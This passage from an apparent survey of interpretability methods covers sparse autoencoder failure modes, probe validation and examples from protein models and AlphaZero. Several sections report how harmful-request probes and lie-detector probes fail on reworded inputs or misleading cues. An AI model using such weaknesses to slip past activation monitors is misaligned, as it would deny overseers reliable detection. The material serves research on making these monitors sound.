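Splitting suggests that a larger dictionary is just a finer version of a smaller one, and that a large enough dictionary would list all the model's concepts. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) tested this idea. It calls a set of units canonical if the set is unique and complete and its units cannot be broken down further.

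One study trained eight SAEs on GPT-2 small, with between 768 and 98,304 latents, and added latents from larger SAEs to smaller ones. An added latent usually improved the smaller SAE's reconstruction if its decoder direction had a cosine below 0.7 with every latent already there. Above 0.7, it tended to make the reconstruction worse because it duplicated information the smaller SAE already captured. By this measure, 657 of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest SAE were new compared with the smallest. One of them fired on "make sure". The smallest SAE had no similar latent, and its reconstruction error was clearly higher on texts where this one was active. Some concepts are therefore missing from small dictionaries, and a researcher who finds no match for a label may need a larger SAE.

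However, some latents in the larger SAEs resembled several latents in a smaller one at once, so they seemed to be combinations. Leask and colleagues explain this with three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary can have six latents, one for each colour and each shape, and a blue square activates two of them. A larger one can have nine, one for each combination, and the blue square activates only one. This saves one active latent, as with "short", but the concepts can be completely independent rather than hierarchical, provided the dictionary has room for all the combinations. The best single match for the label "blue" is then worse in the larger dictionary. If the shapes are equally common, each of its three blue latents has a recall of one third and an F1 score of 0.5, compared with 1 for the single blue latent in the smaller dictionary.

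To look for such combinations, they trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of an SAE with 49,152 latents. This "meta-SAE" had 2,304 latents and described each direction with about four of them. It broke down a latent for Albert Einstein into latents for science, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E. The last looks like another case of a word's latent absorbing its first letter.

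The meta-SAE's latents also resembled those of an ordinary SAE of similar size, which supports the idea that large dictionaries partly recombine the contents of small ones. Given descriptions of the components, a language model picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. But the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, so the Einstein latent may also contain something specific to Einstein. Leask and colleagues conclude that no size gives a canonical dictionary and recommend trying several sizes for each task. They studied only GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B, and their SAEs were smaller than those trained on GPT-4 or Claude 3 Sonnet.

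### Merging in dictionaries that are too small

A smaller dictionary leaves less room for absorption and recombination, but it may have too few latents for two correlated concepts. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) showed that an SAE will then mix them.

In one of their examples, an SAE has a single latent for the general concept $p$ and the specific concept $c$. The general concept occurs alone in 30% of activations and together with the specific one in 10%, and the rest contain neither. If the latent points exactly along $p$, it misses $c$ whenever $c$ occurs, and the average squared error is 0.10. With the same vector for encoding and decoding and no penalty, the best direction is the main eigenvector of

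$$\begin{pmatrix}0.4 & 0.1\\ 0.1 & 0.1\end{pmatrix}$$

The diagonal entries are the frequencies of the two concepts, and 0.1 is also how often they occur together. This eigenvector is proportional to $p + 0.30\,c$ and lowers the error to 0.07. Its cosine with $p$ is 0.96, so it stays close to $p$. If the two concepts occur together in 30% of activations and the general one occurs alone in only 10%, the cosine drops to 0.76.

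In the study's calculations, an L1 penalty didn't move the best direction back to $p$. The latent fires on the same activations either way, so mixing in $c$ doesn't make it less sparse. For concepts that are correlated but not hierarchical, a strong enough penalty did prevent the merging. If two concepts tend to exclude each other, the latent for one includes a negative amount of the other.

Absorption and merging therefore leave different traces on the general latent:

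| | Absorption | Merging |
|---|---|---|
| Room in the dictionary | Both concepts have a latent | Only the general concept has one |
| Cause | Pressure to use few latents | Pressure to reconstruct accurately |
| General latent's encoder direction | Subtracts the specific concept | Includes some of the specific concept |
| General latent's decoder direction | Unchanged | Includes some of the specific concept |
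| Effect of a larger dictionary | Worse | Better |

To look for merging in language models, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso added 64 latents to a trained SAE and continued training it. They also trained a copy without the extra latents on the same text. If the old latents had contained parts of the concepts that the new latents took over, their decoder directions should lose those parts. They measured how much of the difference between the two SAEs' old latents lay in the space spanned by the new latents, then subtracted the amount expected for random directions. In SAEs on Gemma 2 2B with 128 to 65,536 latents, the result was far higher for SAEs with 4,096 or fewer latents than for larger ones, but it stayed above zero at every size.

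Random directions may be too easy a baseline. Activations vary much more along some directions than others, so changes during training and new latents will tend to favour the same directions, even without merging. The steep decline with size is better evidence than the small remainder at 65,536 latents.

In one example of merging, a single latent added to an SAE with 8,192 latents came to respond to style sheets in web pages. The old latent that lost most of the new latent's direction responded to "rel", an HTML attribute that appears mainly in links to style sheets.

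The wrong number of active latents can also cause merging. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) trained SAEs on artificial activations that contained 11 concepts at a time on average. An SAE with 11 active latents recovered the concepts exactly. With 18, some latents were mixtures but many were still correct. With 5, the SAE mixed correlated concepts, and every latent was affected. No one knows the right number for a language model, but too low a number also increases absorption, so it seems safer to err on the high side.

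### Different latents from different random seeds

An SAE's weights start from random values, which affect the latents it learns. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in the random seed. They matched latents one to one between the two SAEs in each pair to maximize the average cosine similarity, once using encoder directions and once using decoder directions. A latent counted as shared if it had the same partner in both matchings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

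SAEs with about 32,000 latents on Pythia 160M shared 42% of their latents, while SAEs with about 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B shared only 30%. Training more SAEs reduced the share of unmatched latents only slowly. With nine seeds on Pythia, about 35% of an SAE's latents still had no counterpart in any of the other eight SAEs.

The overlap fell as dictionaries grew and rose with longer training. SAEs with an L1 penalty overlapped more than TopK SAEs, and earlier studies of smaller L1 SAEs on GPT-2 had found more than 90% of latents shared. Paulo and Belrose doubt that absorption is the main reason some latents aren't shared, because allowing more active latents usually reduces absorption but lowered the overlap in their tests.

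Latents without a counterpart can still be meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A description of it predicted its firing well, although its cosine similarity to the nearest latent in the other SAE was about 0.1. But on average, shared latents had better descriptions and fired more often.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) estimated how likely each latent was to reappear in similar form when an SAE was trained with another seed. Stable latents accounted for most of the reconstruction and most of the effect on the model's predictions. Unstable latents had little effect individually and responded mainly to rare surface forms, which also seems to describe the Supreme Court latent. But together they covered much the same low-dimensional subspaces each time, which the SAEs divided differently.

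Results from a single SAE are weak evidence that a model lacks a labelled concept, or that one particular latent corresponds to the concept. Training SAEs with several seeds and repeating the match would show how much the result depends on chance. If the matched latent changes between seeds but a small group of latents matches the concept equally well each time, the model probably represents the concept in a form that doesn't single out one direction.

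### Concepts that form curves

Some concepts have no single direction to begin with. Some models arrange the weekdays in a circle, for example. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found more such curves and surfaces, which they call manifolds, in Llama 3.1 8B. Temperatures and ages lie along smooth curves, and colours form a bowl-shaped surface arranged by hue and lightness. When the researchers moved an activation gradually from the centre of the "Wednesday" examples to the centre of the "Thursday" examples, the model's predictions also changed gradually, so the model seems to use the shape.

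An SAE can represent such a shape in two ways. A small group of latents can span the whole shape, so that the same latents fire for every value of the concept but with different strengths. Alternatively, each latent can respond to its own part of the shape, which Bhalla and colleagues call tiling. A label such as "Wednesday" would match a latent well under tiling but poorly if a few latents share the whole circle.

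Suppose the seven days are equally common and evenly spaced on a circle, about 51 degrees apart, and a latent fires on anything within 90 degrees of its own direction. If it points at Wednesday, it fires on Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday, so its F1 score for "Wednesday" is 0.5, though a higher threshold would raise it to 1. Trained with another seed, the latent might point halfway between Wednesday and Thursday. It would have the same value for both days, so its F1 score couldn't exceed 0.67 at any threshold. A linear probe separates Wednesday from the other days equally well in both cases, because the circle hasn't changed.

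Bhalla and colleagues suggest that this freedom explains some of the instability between seeds. It would also explain Gerasimov and colleagues' result, since many sets of latents can cover the same circle. Neither finding shows how much of the instability comes from curved concepts.

In practice, the SAEs in the study mixed the two ways. Several latents redundantly covered some parts of a shape, while other parts had very narrow latents of their own. Bhalla and colleagues call this dilution. On artificial activations made from known shapes, small groups of latents captured the shapes best when about four latents were active at a time. The researchers could still recover the shapes by grouping latents that tend to fire together or exclude each other. For a curved concept, it is better to compare the labels with such a group than with any single latent.

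### Nested dictionaries and cosine scoring

Matryoshka SAEs were designed to address absorption. The innermost dictionary must reconstruct the activation without the other latents, and it may have only 128 of its own. It has no room for a latent for the word "short", so if its "starts with S" latent failed to fire on that word, no other latent in that dictionary could correct the error. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) confirmed this on artificial activations, where a plain SAE absorbed the general concepts and a Matryoshka SAE recovered them.

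But small dictionaries like the inner one tend to merge concepts, so Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso gave the inner dictionaries less weight in training. Absorption subtracts the specific concept from the general latent's encoder direction and merging adds it, so with the right weight the two errors can cancel out. They tested this on Gemma 2 2B with five nested dictionaries of 128 to 32,768 latents, each weighted at a fixed fraction of the next larger one. With a fraction of about 0.75, which gives the innermost dictionary about a third of the full weight, the SAE did better on sparse probing than either a plain SAE or a standard Matryoshka SAE, and absorption stayed low. However, they show that no single weight can always balance both errors for every concept.

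Naihin and Stambler (*Size Doesn't Matter*, 2026) changed how the encoder scores latents. In a standard encoder, the dot product grows with the length of the activation, so a long activation raises the scores of many latents, even those that point in a rather different direction. Most recent language models rescale activations to a standard length before each processing step, so the original length has little effect on the model. In one test, swapping the directions of two random activations changed the model's output 219 times as much as swapping their lengths.

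Their score for latent $i$ is

$$s_i(x) = e^{b}\,\lVert x \rVert^{a}\cos(x, w_i) + b_{\text{enc},i}$$

where $x$ is the activation after subtracting the decoder's offset and $w_i$ is the encoder direction. Training chooses the exponent $a$. A value of 1 gives the ordinary dot product, up to a constant factor, and 0 ignores length altogether. It settled at about 0.26 when all latents shared one exponent. With separate exponents, the average was about 0.08 and none exceeded 0.5.

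They compared the encoders on Qwen3-8B, using SAEs with 65,536 latents and eight labelled tasks:

| | Standard encoder | Cosine, shared exponent | Cosine, separate exponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the best one-latent probe | 0.667 | 0.808 | 0.813 |
| Share of variance reconstructed | 0.770 | 0.769 | 0.771 |

The one-latent probe improved by more than 14 percentage points with no loss in reconstruction. With five latents, the gain for separate exponents was still 9.4 points. Most of this gain came from latents that the standard SAE didn't have. Naihin and Stambler found 8,661 standard latents with a close counterpart in the cosine SAE. When they limited both probes to these pairs, the gap shrank to 2.0 points. The other 55,789 standard latents had 86% of their activity on the quarter of tokens with the longest activations.

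Part of this gain may come from correcting a fault in the standard SAE they used, whose reconstructions of the longest activations were 9.5 times too long on average. They report a similar fault in an SAE that others trained, so it isn't unique to their training run. SAEs trained in other ways may improve less.

The benefit also varied by model and task, and was only 3.4 points on Gemma 2 2B. The standard encoder did better in deep layers of models that use an older form of rescaling. It was also 3.5 points ahead on sentiment, perhaps because the length of the activation carries useful information there. A language model rated about a fifth of each encoder's latents as interpretable, so the cosine latents matched the eight sets of labels better but were no easier to describe in general.

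Neither remedy changes the assumption that each latent adds one fixed direction, so a circle of weekdays still has to be spread over several latents. Cosine scoring also keeps the limit on active latents, and one latent for "short" still uses less of that limit than two. Training with three seeds gave almost the same probing accuracy, but this doesn't show that the three SAEs had the same latents.

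## When a probe succeeds without a concept the model uses

An SAE can split, absorb or merge a concept that a probe detects easily. But a latent and a probe can also disagree because the probe succeeded without finding a concept the model uses.

Suppose a probe separates texts about indoor team sports from other texts with 95% accuracy on new examples. The activations then contain enough information to predict the label, but the model may not represent "indoor team sport" as a property of its own. It may instead have separate directions for basketball, volleyball and handball, which the probe adds up. In that case, an SAE with one latent for each sport would describe the model better than the probe does, although none of its latents matches the label. Training the probe on basketball and volleyball and testing it on handball could help distinguish the two cases, since the sum of the basketball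 and volleyball directions shouldn't help much with handball.

Even if the model represents the property, it may not use it. For example, translating a sports report may hardly depend on whether people play the game indoors. To show that the model uses the property, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the output changes.

### Fitting arbitrary labels

A dense probe has so many weights that it can fit labels with no meaning at all. An activation in Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 numbers. For 300 labelled examples, let $X$ be the table with one activation per row, and let $y$ list the labels as +1 and −1. A probe classifies every training example correctly if

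$$Xw = y$$

If the examples are in general position, no row is a weighted sum of the others, and the equation has a solution whatever the labels are:

$$w = X^{\top}(XX^{\top})^{-1}y$$

A probe with an offset can fit every possible labelling of up to 2,305 examples, so it can reach 100% training accuracy even if a researcher chooses each label by flipping a coin. With 4,610 examples, it can fit half of all possible labellings.

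Probes often fit their training data perfectly in practice too. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained probes for 148 kinds of object on the image model ResNet50, using 50 positive and 50 negative pictures for each. All 148 training sets were perfectly separable. *RAPTOR* (2026) reports zero training error for 152 of 168 combinations of text collection and layer. Many of these labels may correspond to real concepts in the model, but training accuracy can't distinguish them from labels assigned by coin flips.

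A probe trained on coin flips gets about half of new examples right, so only accuracy on held-out examples counts. Choosing the best single latent leaves less room for fitting random labels. If 16,384 latents each fired on a random half of the 300 examples, the best one would match only about 62% of the coin flips.

### Control tasks and selectivity

Held-out accuracy can still mislead if the held-out examples repeat material from the training data. A probe for parts of speech could learn to identify each word from its activation and memorise that word's usual label. Most words in the test texts also occur in the training texts, so the memorised labels would work there too.

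Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can memorise. For each distinct word, they drew one of 45 part-of-speech labels at random and used it wherever the word occurred. These labels have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can only learn them word by word. They then computed

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{Acc}_{\text{real}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{control}}$$

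On ELMo, a language model from 2018, a linear probe was 97.2% accurate on the real labels and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. It could memorise almost any labels, so its high accuracy was weak evidence about ELMo. Reducing the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 and barely lowered accuracy on the real labels.

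The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% versus 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 versus 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe may be more accurate on the first layer simply because the word is easier to identify there.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task rewards pure memorisation because it gives each word the same label everywhere, whereas a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe based on prompts reached 74.5% on the control task and ranked worst in the study by selectivity, although another test had ranked it best.

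Researchers still use control tasks on current language models, as in *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025), but recent results show how much selectivity depends on the control. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) tracked selectivity during the training of two models. For the distance between grammatically linked words, selectivity was negative at every stage, because memorising a random value for each word was easier than working out the real one from context. For tasks about short word sequences, the training and test sets had no sequences in common, so memorisation didn't help. The control probe scored below zero, so selectivity was higher than the real probe's score.

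A good control therefore tests for the shortcut that a particular probe could take. Mehrafarin and Konstas's reasoning probes could have relied on position, because activations from early in the chain of thought led to correct answers more often than later ones. To control for this, they shuffled the labels among activations from the same position, which keeps each position's share of correct answers the same. All 50 probes had a higher AUROC on the real labels than on the shuffled ones, by an average of 0.284 for Llama and 0.263 for Qwen, so position alone doesn't explain their success.

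A probe can have high selectivity without detecting the property it was trained to find, although *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) treats high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode that property. If the basketball texts are longer than the others in both the training and the test set, a probe that reads only length will do well on the real labels and badly on random ones, so its selectivity will be high even though it hasn't detected basketball. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) points out that control tasks test positive findings, and that a negative finding, such as a low probe score, means something only if the probe had enough statistical power to detect the property.

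### Cues that accompany the label

The positive and negative examples in a labelled collection often come from different sources, so they may differ in length, topic or punctuation as well as in the concept. *Excess Separability* (2026) therefore requires two controls: random labels and the strongest classifier that can be built from these surface differences.

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) compared probes that detect harmful requests with a naive Bayes classifier, which only counts words and short word sequences and doesn't use the model's activations. The probes were more than 98% accurate on held-out examples from the collections they were trained on, but the classifier was also over 95% accurate in most cases.

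The probes then failed on new collections. One probe for Llama 3.1 70B, trained on harmful questions from ForbiddenQuestions and ordinary instructions from Alpaca, detected only 0.5% of the harmful requests in HarmBench and 0.4% of those in AdvBench. Random guessing would have detected half, so the cue the probe had learned was misleading on these collections. It may have learned to tell questions from instructions, in which case it would classify harmful instructions as ordinary.

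To find out what the probes responded to, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o make harmful requests harmless without changing their structure. For example, "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". A probe for Llama 3.1 8B wrongly flagged 79% of the harmless versions of AdvBench requests. When GPT-4o also reworded them, the probe flagged 4%. The probes also flagged 40 to 80% of harmless questions with alarming words, such as "How to kill a Python process".

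Some cues are harder to notice than wording. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested linear probes from earlier studies of truth and deception. In one test, the prompt asks for the sum of 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the possible answers are "(13)" and "[11]", so only the false answer follows the instruction. On Llama 3.3 70B, all but one of the earlier probes had an AUROC below 0.4, and most were below 0.2, which means they usually ranked the false answer above the true one. The remaining probe had an AUROC of 0 on another test.

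In a further test, the model played characters such as a flat-earther. One probe had an AUROC of 0.90 when the true answers came from the ordinary assistant and the false ones from the character. In that setup, the prompt alone was enough to predict the label. When the researchers put both answers after the same character prompt, the probe's AUROC dropped to 0.33.

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues tested how well a probe can detect a concept from cues alone by training one without any examples of the concept. They first trained a normal probe for a concept such as "horse" and collected 50 pictures without horses that it mistook for horse pictures. They then trained a second probe to separate these pictures from other pictures without horses. Averaged over 148 concepts, the second kind of probe was 74% accurate at detecting the real concept, compared with 81% for the normal kind. The directions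 of the two probes had an average cosine similarity of 0.62.

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues conclude that normal probes rely heavily on spurious correlations. The 74% accuracy is good evidence that a probe can do well without learning the concept. The cosine similarity is weaker evidence, because the pictures for the second probe were selected using the normal probe, which would make the two probes' directions similar anyway.

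### Removing what the probe reads

A probe that reads a property correctly doesn't show that the model uses it. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether BERT, a 2018 language model, uses certain properties by removing them from its last layer and measuring how well it still predicted words. To remove a property, they trained a linear probe for it, removed the directions that probe used from the activations, and trained a new probe on what was left. They repeated this until no probe did clearly better than always guessing the most common label.

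Removing many directions can hurt the model's performance regardless of what those directions represent, so as a control they also removed the same number of random directions. In another control, they gave the model the correct labels back and retrained the last step to see whether its performance recovered.

In the table, the model could see the word it had to predict, so its accuracy was about 94% before any removal. The last two columns come from a rerun in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025).

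| Property | Probe accuracy | Word prediction after removal | After random removal | Rerun: after removal by class means | Rerun: after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% | 79.5% | 94.0% |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% | 65.4% | 93.9% |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% | 86.9% | 94.1% |
| Type of name | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% | not tested | not tested |
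| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% | not tested | not tested |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 94.3% | 93.9% | not tested | not tested |

Probes could read where phrases start and end, but removing this information didn't harm word prediction. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the effect of removal. But when BERT had to predict hidden words, as it does in training, removing the phrase boundaries lowered accuracy by 0.8 and 1.5 percentage points, slightly more than random removal did.

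The rerun shows that the original method exaggerated the importance of some properties. To remove grammatical relations, Elazar and colleagues deleted 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's activations, which left little other information. When Dobrzeniecka and colleagues repeated the procedure, random removal did more damage than targeted removal for two of the three properties they tested. They then removed only one direction per class, based on the difference between the class average and the average of the other classes. This made the property almost as hard for a linear probe to read as the original method did. It harmed word prediction much less than the original method, but clearly more than random removal. This result supports the claim that BERT uses grammar, but the rerun didn't include phrase boundaries.

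The opposite error is to remove too little. Many studies delete a single probe direction and conclude from a small effect that the model doesn't use the property. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows why this inference can fail. Suppose an activation stores a property $y$ twice, as $(y, y)$, and the probe reads the first number. Deleting that number leaves $(0, y)$. A new probe can still read $y$ perfectly from the second number, and so can the model if it relies on that number.

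Jiang found this in small models that track whether a count is odd or how deeply brackets are nested. After the deletion, a new probe was as accurate as the old one in every case checked. When Jiang instead deleted directions until no linear probe could detect the property, two pretrained models lost 71% and 89% of their accuracy, compared with less than 3% for random directions. The result for phrase boundaries in BERT passes this check because Elazar and colleagues kept removing directions until new linear probes failed, though information that a nonlinear probe could detect could have remained.

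Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, report another mismatch. Their two-layer models predict closing brackets. Probes could decode how deeply the brackets were nested, but deleting the probes' directions had almost no effect. Blocking the model's attention to the matching opening bracket lowered accuracy on distant pairs by 97 percentage points, compared with 1.4 points for blocking attention to a random position. However, other interventions suggest that the nesting information helps direct this attention, so the model may still use it.

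A model can also use information that probes recover poorly. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models that count objects. Swapping some middle-layer activations changed the model's answer, although probes could recover little about the count from them. In the last layer, probes recovered the count well from the objects' activations, but swapping these no longer affected the answer.

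### Filtering a concept vector with SAE latents

SAE latents can also help clean up the directions that supervised methods find. *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering* (2025) addresses the tendency of a probe or a difference in means to pick up random features of the training texts. It ranks latents by how much their average value differs between positive and negative examples, keeps the highest-ranked ones, and refits the probe or the difference in means on activations rebuilt from them.

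When used to steer Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B, the filtered vectors produced the target concept more often overall than the unfiltered ones, but the plain probe worked better for AI coordination and corrigibility. Each concept had 50 test prompts, so a success rate near 50% has a standard error of 7 percentage points, and small differences between methods could be due to chance.

The filter can only remove noise that is similar in both groups. Suppose a basketball latent averages 3 on the positive texts and 0 on the negative ones, a latent for long texts averages 2 and 1, and a latent for commas averages 1 on both. Keeping the two latents whose averages differ most removes the comma latent but keeps the length latent. The labels alone can't show that the length latent should be removed too.

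### Better contrasts for probes and latents

Better training data can solve much of this problem without an SAE. Von Klinski and colleagues trained an ordinary logistic probe on simple factual statements, true and false, with and without negation. They added questions with prompts instructing the model to answer incorrectly. For these questions, the false answer follows the instruction and is also more likely than the true one, so the probe can't use obedience or likelihood as a proxy for truth.

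On Llama 3.3 70B, this probe had an AUROC of 1.00 on all three tests for misleading cues, as expected from training data designed to separate these cues from truth. The test with characters is more informative. When both answers followed the same character prompt, the probe reached 0.98, compared with 0.90 for the best earlier probe, and it stayed at or above 0.90 on two Gemma models. But on Gemma 4 31B, an earlier probe passed the three cue tests almost perfectly and still had an AUROC of only 0.17 on the test with characters, so other misleading cues must exist.

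Wang and colleagues' experiments suggest two further precautions. Testing the probe on a dataset from another source exposes cues specific to the first, and a simple word-count classifier shows how much of the probe's accuracy surface differences could explain.

If researchers choose a latent with the same labels they would use to train a probe, the same misleading cues can affect their choice, as suggested by the tennis latent that matched "sports ball" in Klotz and colleagues' study. The advantage of a latent is that its direction doesn't depend on the labels. A dense probe can mix basketball and length in whatever proportion best fits the training texts, while an SAE may have a separate latent for each. But the labels must distinguish the two for researchers to choose the right one, so choosing a latent requires the same careful contrasts as training a probe.

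## When the human labels are incomplete, wrong or too coarse

Careful contrasts can't fix a comparison that relies on faulty labels. When a latent fires on an example without the label, this counts as a false positive in the F1 score, even if the annotator overlooked the concept. Suppose annotators missed a fifth of the basketball texts. A latent that fires on every basketball text and nothing else would have a measured precision of 0.80 and an F1 score of 0.89. A latent that missed the same texts as the annotators would have an F1 score of 1.

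Training on incomplete labels also penalises a probe for recognising the texts that annotators overlooked. Random gaps mostly make the probe less confident, but if the annotators overlooked one kind of text, such as reports on wheelchair basketball, the probe can learn to exclude it too. The SAE was not trained on the labels, so its latent may be right where the probe and the labels are both wrong. Determining whether it is right requires evidence from outside the labelled collection.

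### Protein latents and database annotations

Text collections contain such errors too, but proteins are a good test case because several databases annotate them. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and a protein language model learns to predict hidden amino acids from the rest of the chain. *InterPLM* (Simon and Zou, 2024) trained SAEs on all six layers of a small version of the protein model ESM-2. The model's activations have 320 numbers, and each SAE had 10,240 latents. The concepts came from Swiss-Prot, the reviewed part of a large protein database. Simon and Zou turned its annotations into labels for single amino acids in 50,000 proteins, covering 433 concepts such as binding sites, zinc fingers and helical regions.

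Swiss-Prot often marks a whole domain, a stretch that may be hundreds of amino acids long, while a latent may respond to only a few positions in it. Latent 7653 fires on two positions in each tyrosine recombinase domain. Its precision on the test proteins is perfect, but its recall is 0.011, which gives an F1 score of 0.02. Simon and Zou therefore kept precision per amino acid but counted recall per domain:

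$$\text{precision}=\frac{\text{correctly marked amino acids}}{\text{all marked amino acids}},\qquad \text{recall}=\frac{\text{domains with at least one correct mark}}{\text{all domains}}$$

Latent 7653 marks two amino acids in every domain, so its recall becomes 1.

This version of recall overstates performance on long domains. A latent that fires on a random 1% of amino acids would hit about 95% of domains with 300 amino acids. If the label covered a third of all amino acids, this random latent would have an F1 score of 0.49. Its F1 score would be much lower on rarer labels, because its precision would be very low. Simon and Zou also ran a control in which they shuffled the values within ESM-2's weights and trained new SAEs on the result. None of those latents reached an F1 score above 0.5 for a Swiss-Prot concept, although hundreds matched a single type of amino acid.

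The preprint's counts use the same cut-off of 0.5, which a match had to pass on two separate halves of the proteins:

| | Neurons | SAE latents |
|---|---|---|
| Units per layer | 320 | 10,240 |
| Units that match a concept, best layer | 46 | 2,548 |
| Share of units, best layer | 14% | 25% |
| Distinct concepts matched, at most | 15 | 143 |

The SAE has 32 times as many units, so the increase from 46 to 2,548 exaggerates its advantage. The increase from 15 to 143 concepts is a better measure, though searching more units also gives more chances to find a match.

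Even so, about two thirds of the concepts had no matching latent, and across the layers fewer than a fifth of the latents had a matching concept. Some of the unmatched latents may be artefacts, but the databases are also far from complete. According to *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model*, one database of short protein motifs had only about 350 entries as of 2025. To add an entry, researchers must find regions with the same function and then align them to extract the shared pattern.

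### A latent that pointed to a missing label

Latent 939 fires on one amino acid in the Nudix box, a short motif that binds metal ions in a family of enzymes. Every protein on which it fired strongly had the Nudix label in Swiss-Prot except B2GFH1. In that protein, the region around the amino acid where the latent fired closely resembled the labelled motifs. Simon and Zou then found a Nudix motif listed for the protein in InterPro, another database.

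The InterPro entry confirms that the motif occurs somewhere in the protein, but not that it lies where the latent fired, and it isn't a laboratory test. Still, the entry and the resemblance together make a missing label much more likely than a false alarm. InterPro also supported a second case, in which latent 436 fired on a protein that lacked the label for a peptidase S1 domain. In a third case, the positions where a latent fired suggested binding sites in bacterial enzymes that attach sugars, but Simon and Zou say this still needs validation.

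They write that such false positives often indicate missing annotations, but they give a few examples and no rate. Experts could estimate the rate by judging a random sample of unlabelled proteins, some where the latent fires and some where it doesn't, without knowing which are which. Reviewing only the proteins where the latent fires could raise its measured precision, but wouldn't find missing labels on proteins where it doesn't fire.

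Laboratory measurements offer a check that doesn't depend on human annotations. *Decoding Loss-of-Function Variants with Sparse Concept Features of ESM-2* (2026) matched latents to annotations on normal proteins, then measured those latents in mutated ones. Proteins had lost more function in experiments when the mutation pushed a matched latent below its normal value at more positions. The method didn't use the experimental results to find or match the latents.

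### Correct labels at the wrong level of detail

Three latents in the ESM-2 study had the same best-matching label, the barrel-shaped part of a family of bacterial transport proteins called TonB-dependent receptors. Their F1 scores were 0.998, 0.793 and 0.611. Simon and Zou found that the two lower-scoring latents respond to barrel structures in general, including ones in other proteins, so they might score much higher against a broader label.

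A label can also be too broad. Three other latents fire on different parts of the binding site in protein kinases, a large family of enzymes, but the Swiss-Prot label for a kinase covers the whole domain. The adapted recall does not penalize a latent for marking only part of a domain, but it hides the difference between these latents. It makes sense to test a latent against broader and narrower versions of the label before calling the latent imprecise.

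### Human chess concepts in AlphaZero

DeepMind's chess program AlphaZero learned only by playing against itself. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) trained linear probes to find human chess concepts in its network. They labelled positions from 100,000 human games using formulas, some taken from the conventional chess engine Stockfish 8 and 116 they wrote themselves. Some labels were yes-or-no properties, such as whether the player to move has both bishops, and others were numerical scores for things like threats.

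Probes had difficulty reading many concepts from AlphaZero until about step 32,000 of its one million training steps. From then on, the probes' scores rose quickly across roughly the first ten layers and then levelled off. Probes on the raw board or on the untrained network usually did much worse, and probes for random labels scored zero throughout. AlphaZero had therefore come to encode information that matches many human concepts without being given those concepts.

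The match with Stockfish's score for threats first improved and then weakened as AlphaZero became stronger. Treating Stockfish's formula as the truth would imply that AlphaZero partly lost the concept while its play improved. AlphaZero may instead have developed a better way to assess threats, or one that a linear probe can't read. The correlation alone doesn't distinguish these explanations.

The probe's errors on Stockfish's overall score are more informative. McGrath and colleagues examined the 0.05% of test positions with the largest errors. In 12 of them, the probe rated White's position higher than Stockfish's formula did, and in all 12 Black was about to lose the queen or at least could have it captured. The formula scores the board as it stands, so it still counts the queen. AlphaZero's activations probably reflected the possible capture. The labels followed the formula correctly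 but were poor assessments of who was winning.

### Chess concepts without a human name

Labels from existing formulas can't reveal a concept that nobody has defined. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for such concepts in AlphaZero without using an SAE. To choose a move, AlphaZero searches through possible lines of play. For a given position, the researchers compared the activations $z_t^{+}$ along its preferred line with the activations $z_t^{-}$ along a worse one, and looked for a sparse vector $v$ that separates them:

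$$\min_v \lVert v\rVert_1 \quad\text{subject to}\quad v\cdot z_t^{+}\ge v\cdot z_t^{-}\ \text{ for every step } t$$

(A vector of zeros would also satisfy the condition as printed, so the actual computation presumably requires a margin.) They added other inferior lines that branch off later, so fewer vectors fit by accident. They used only positions where two versions of AlphaZero of different strength disagreed about the best move.

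Most of the resulting vectors were of no use, and two filters removed them:

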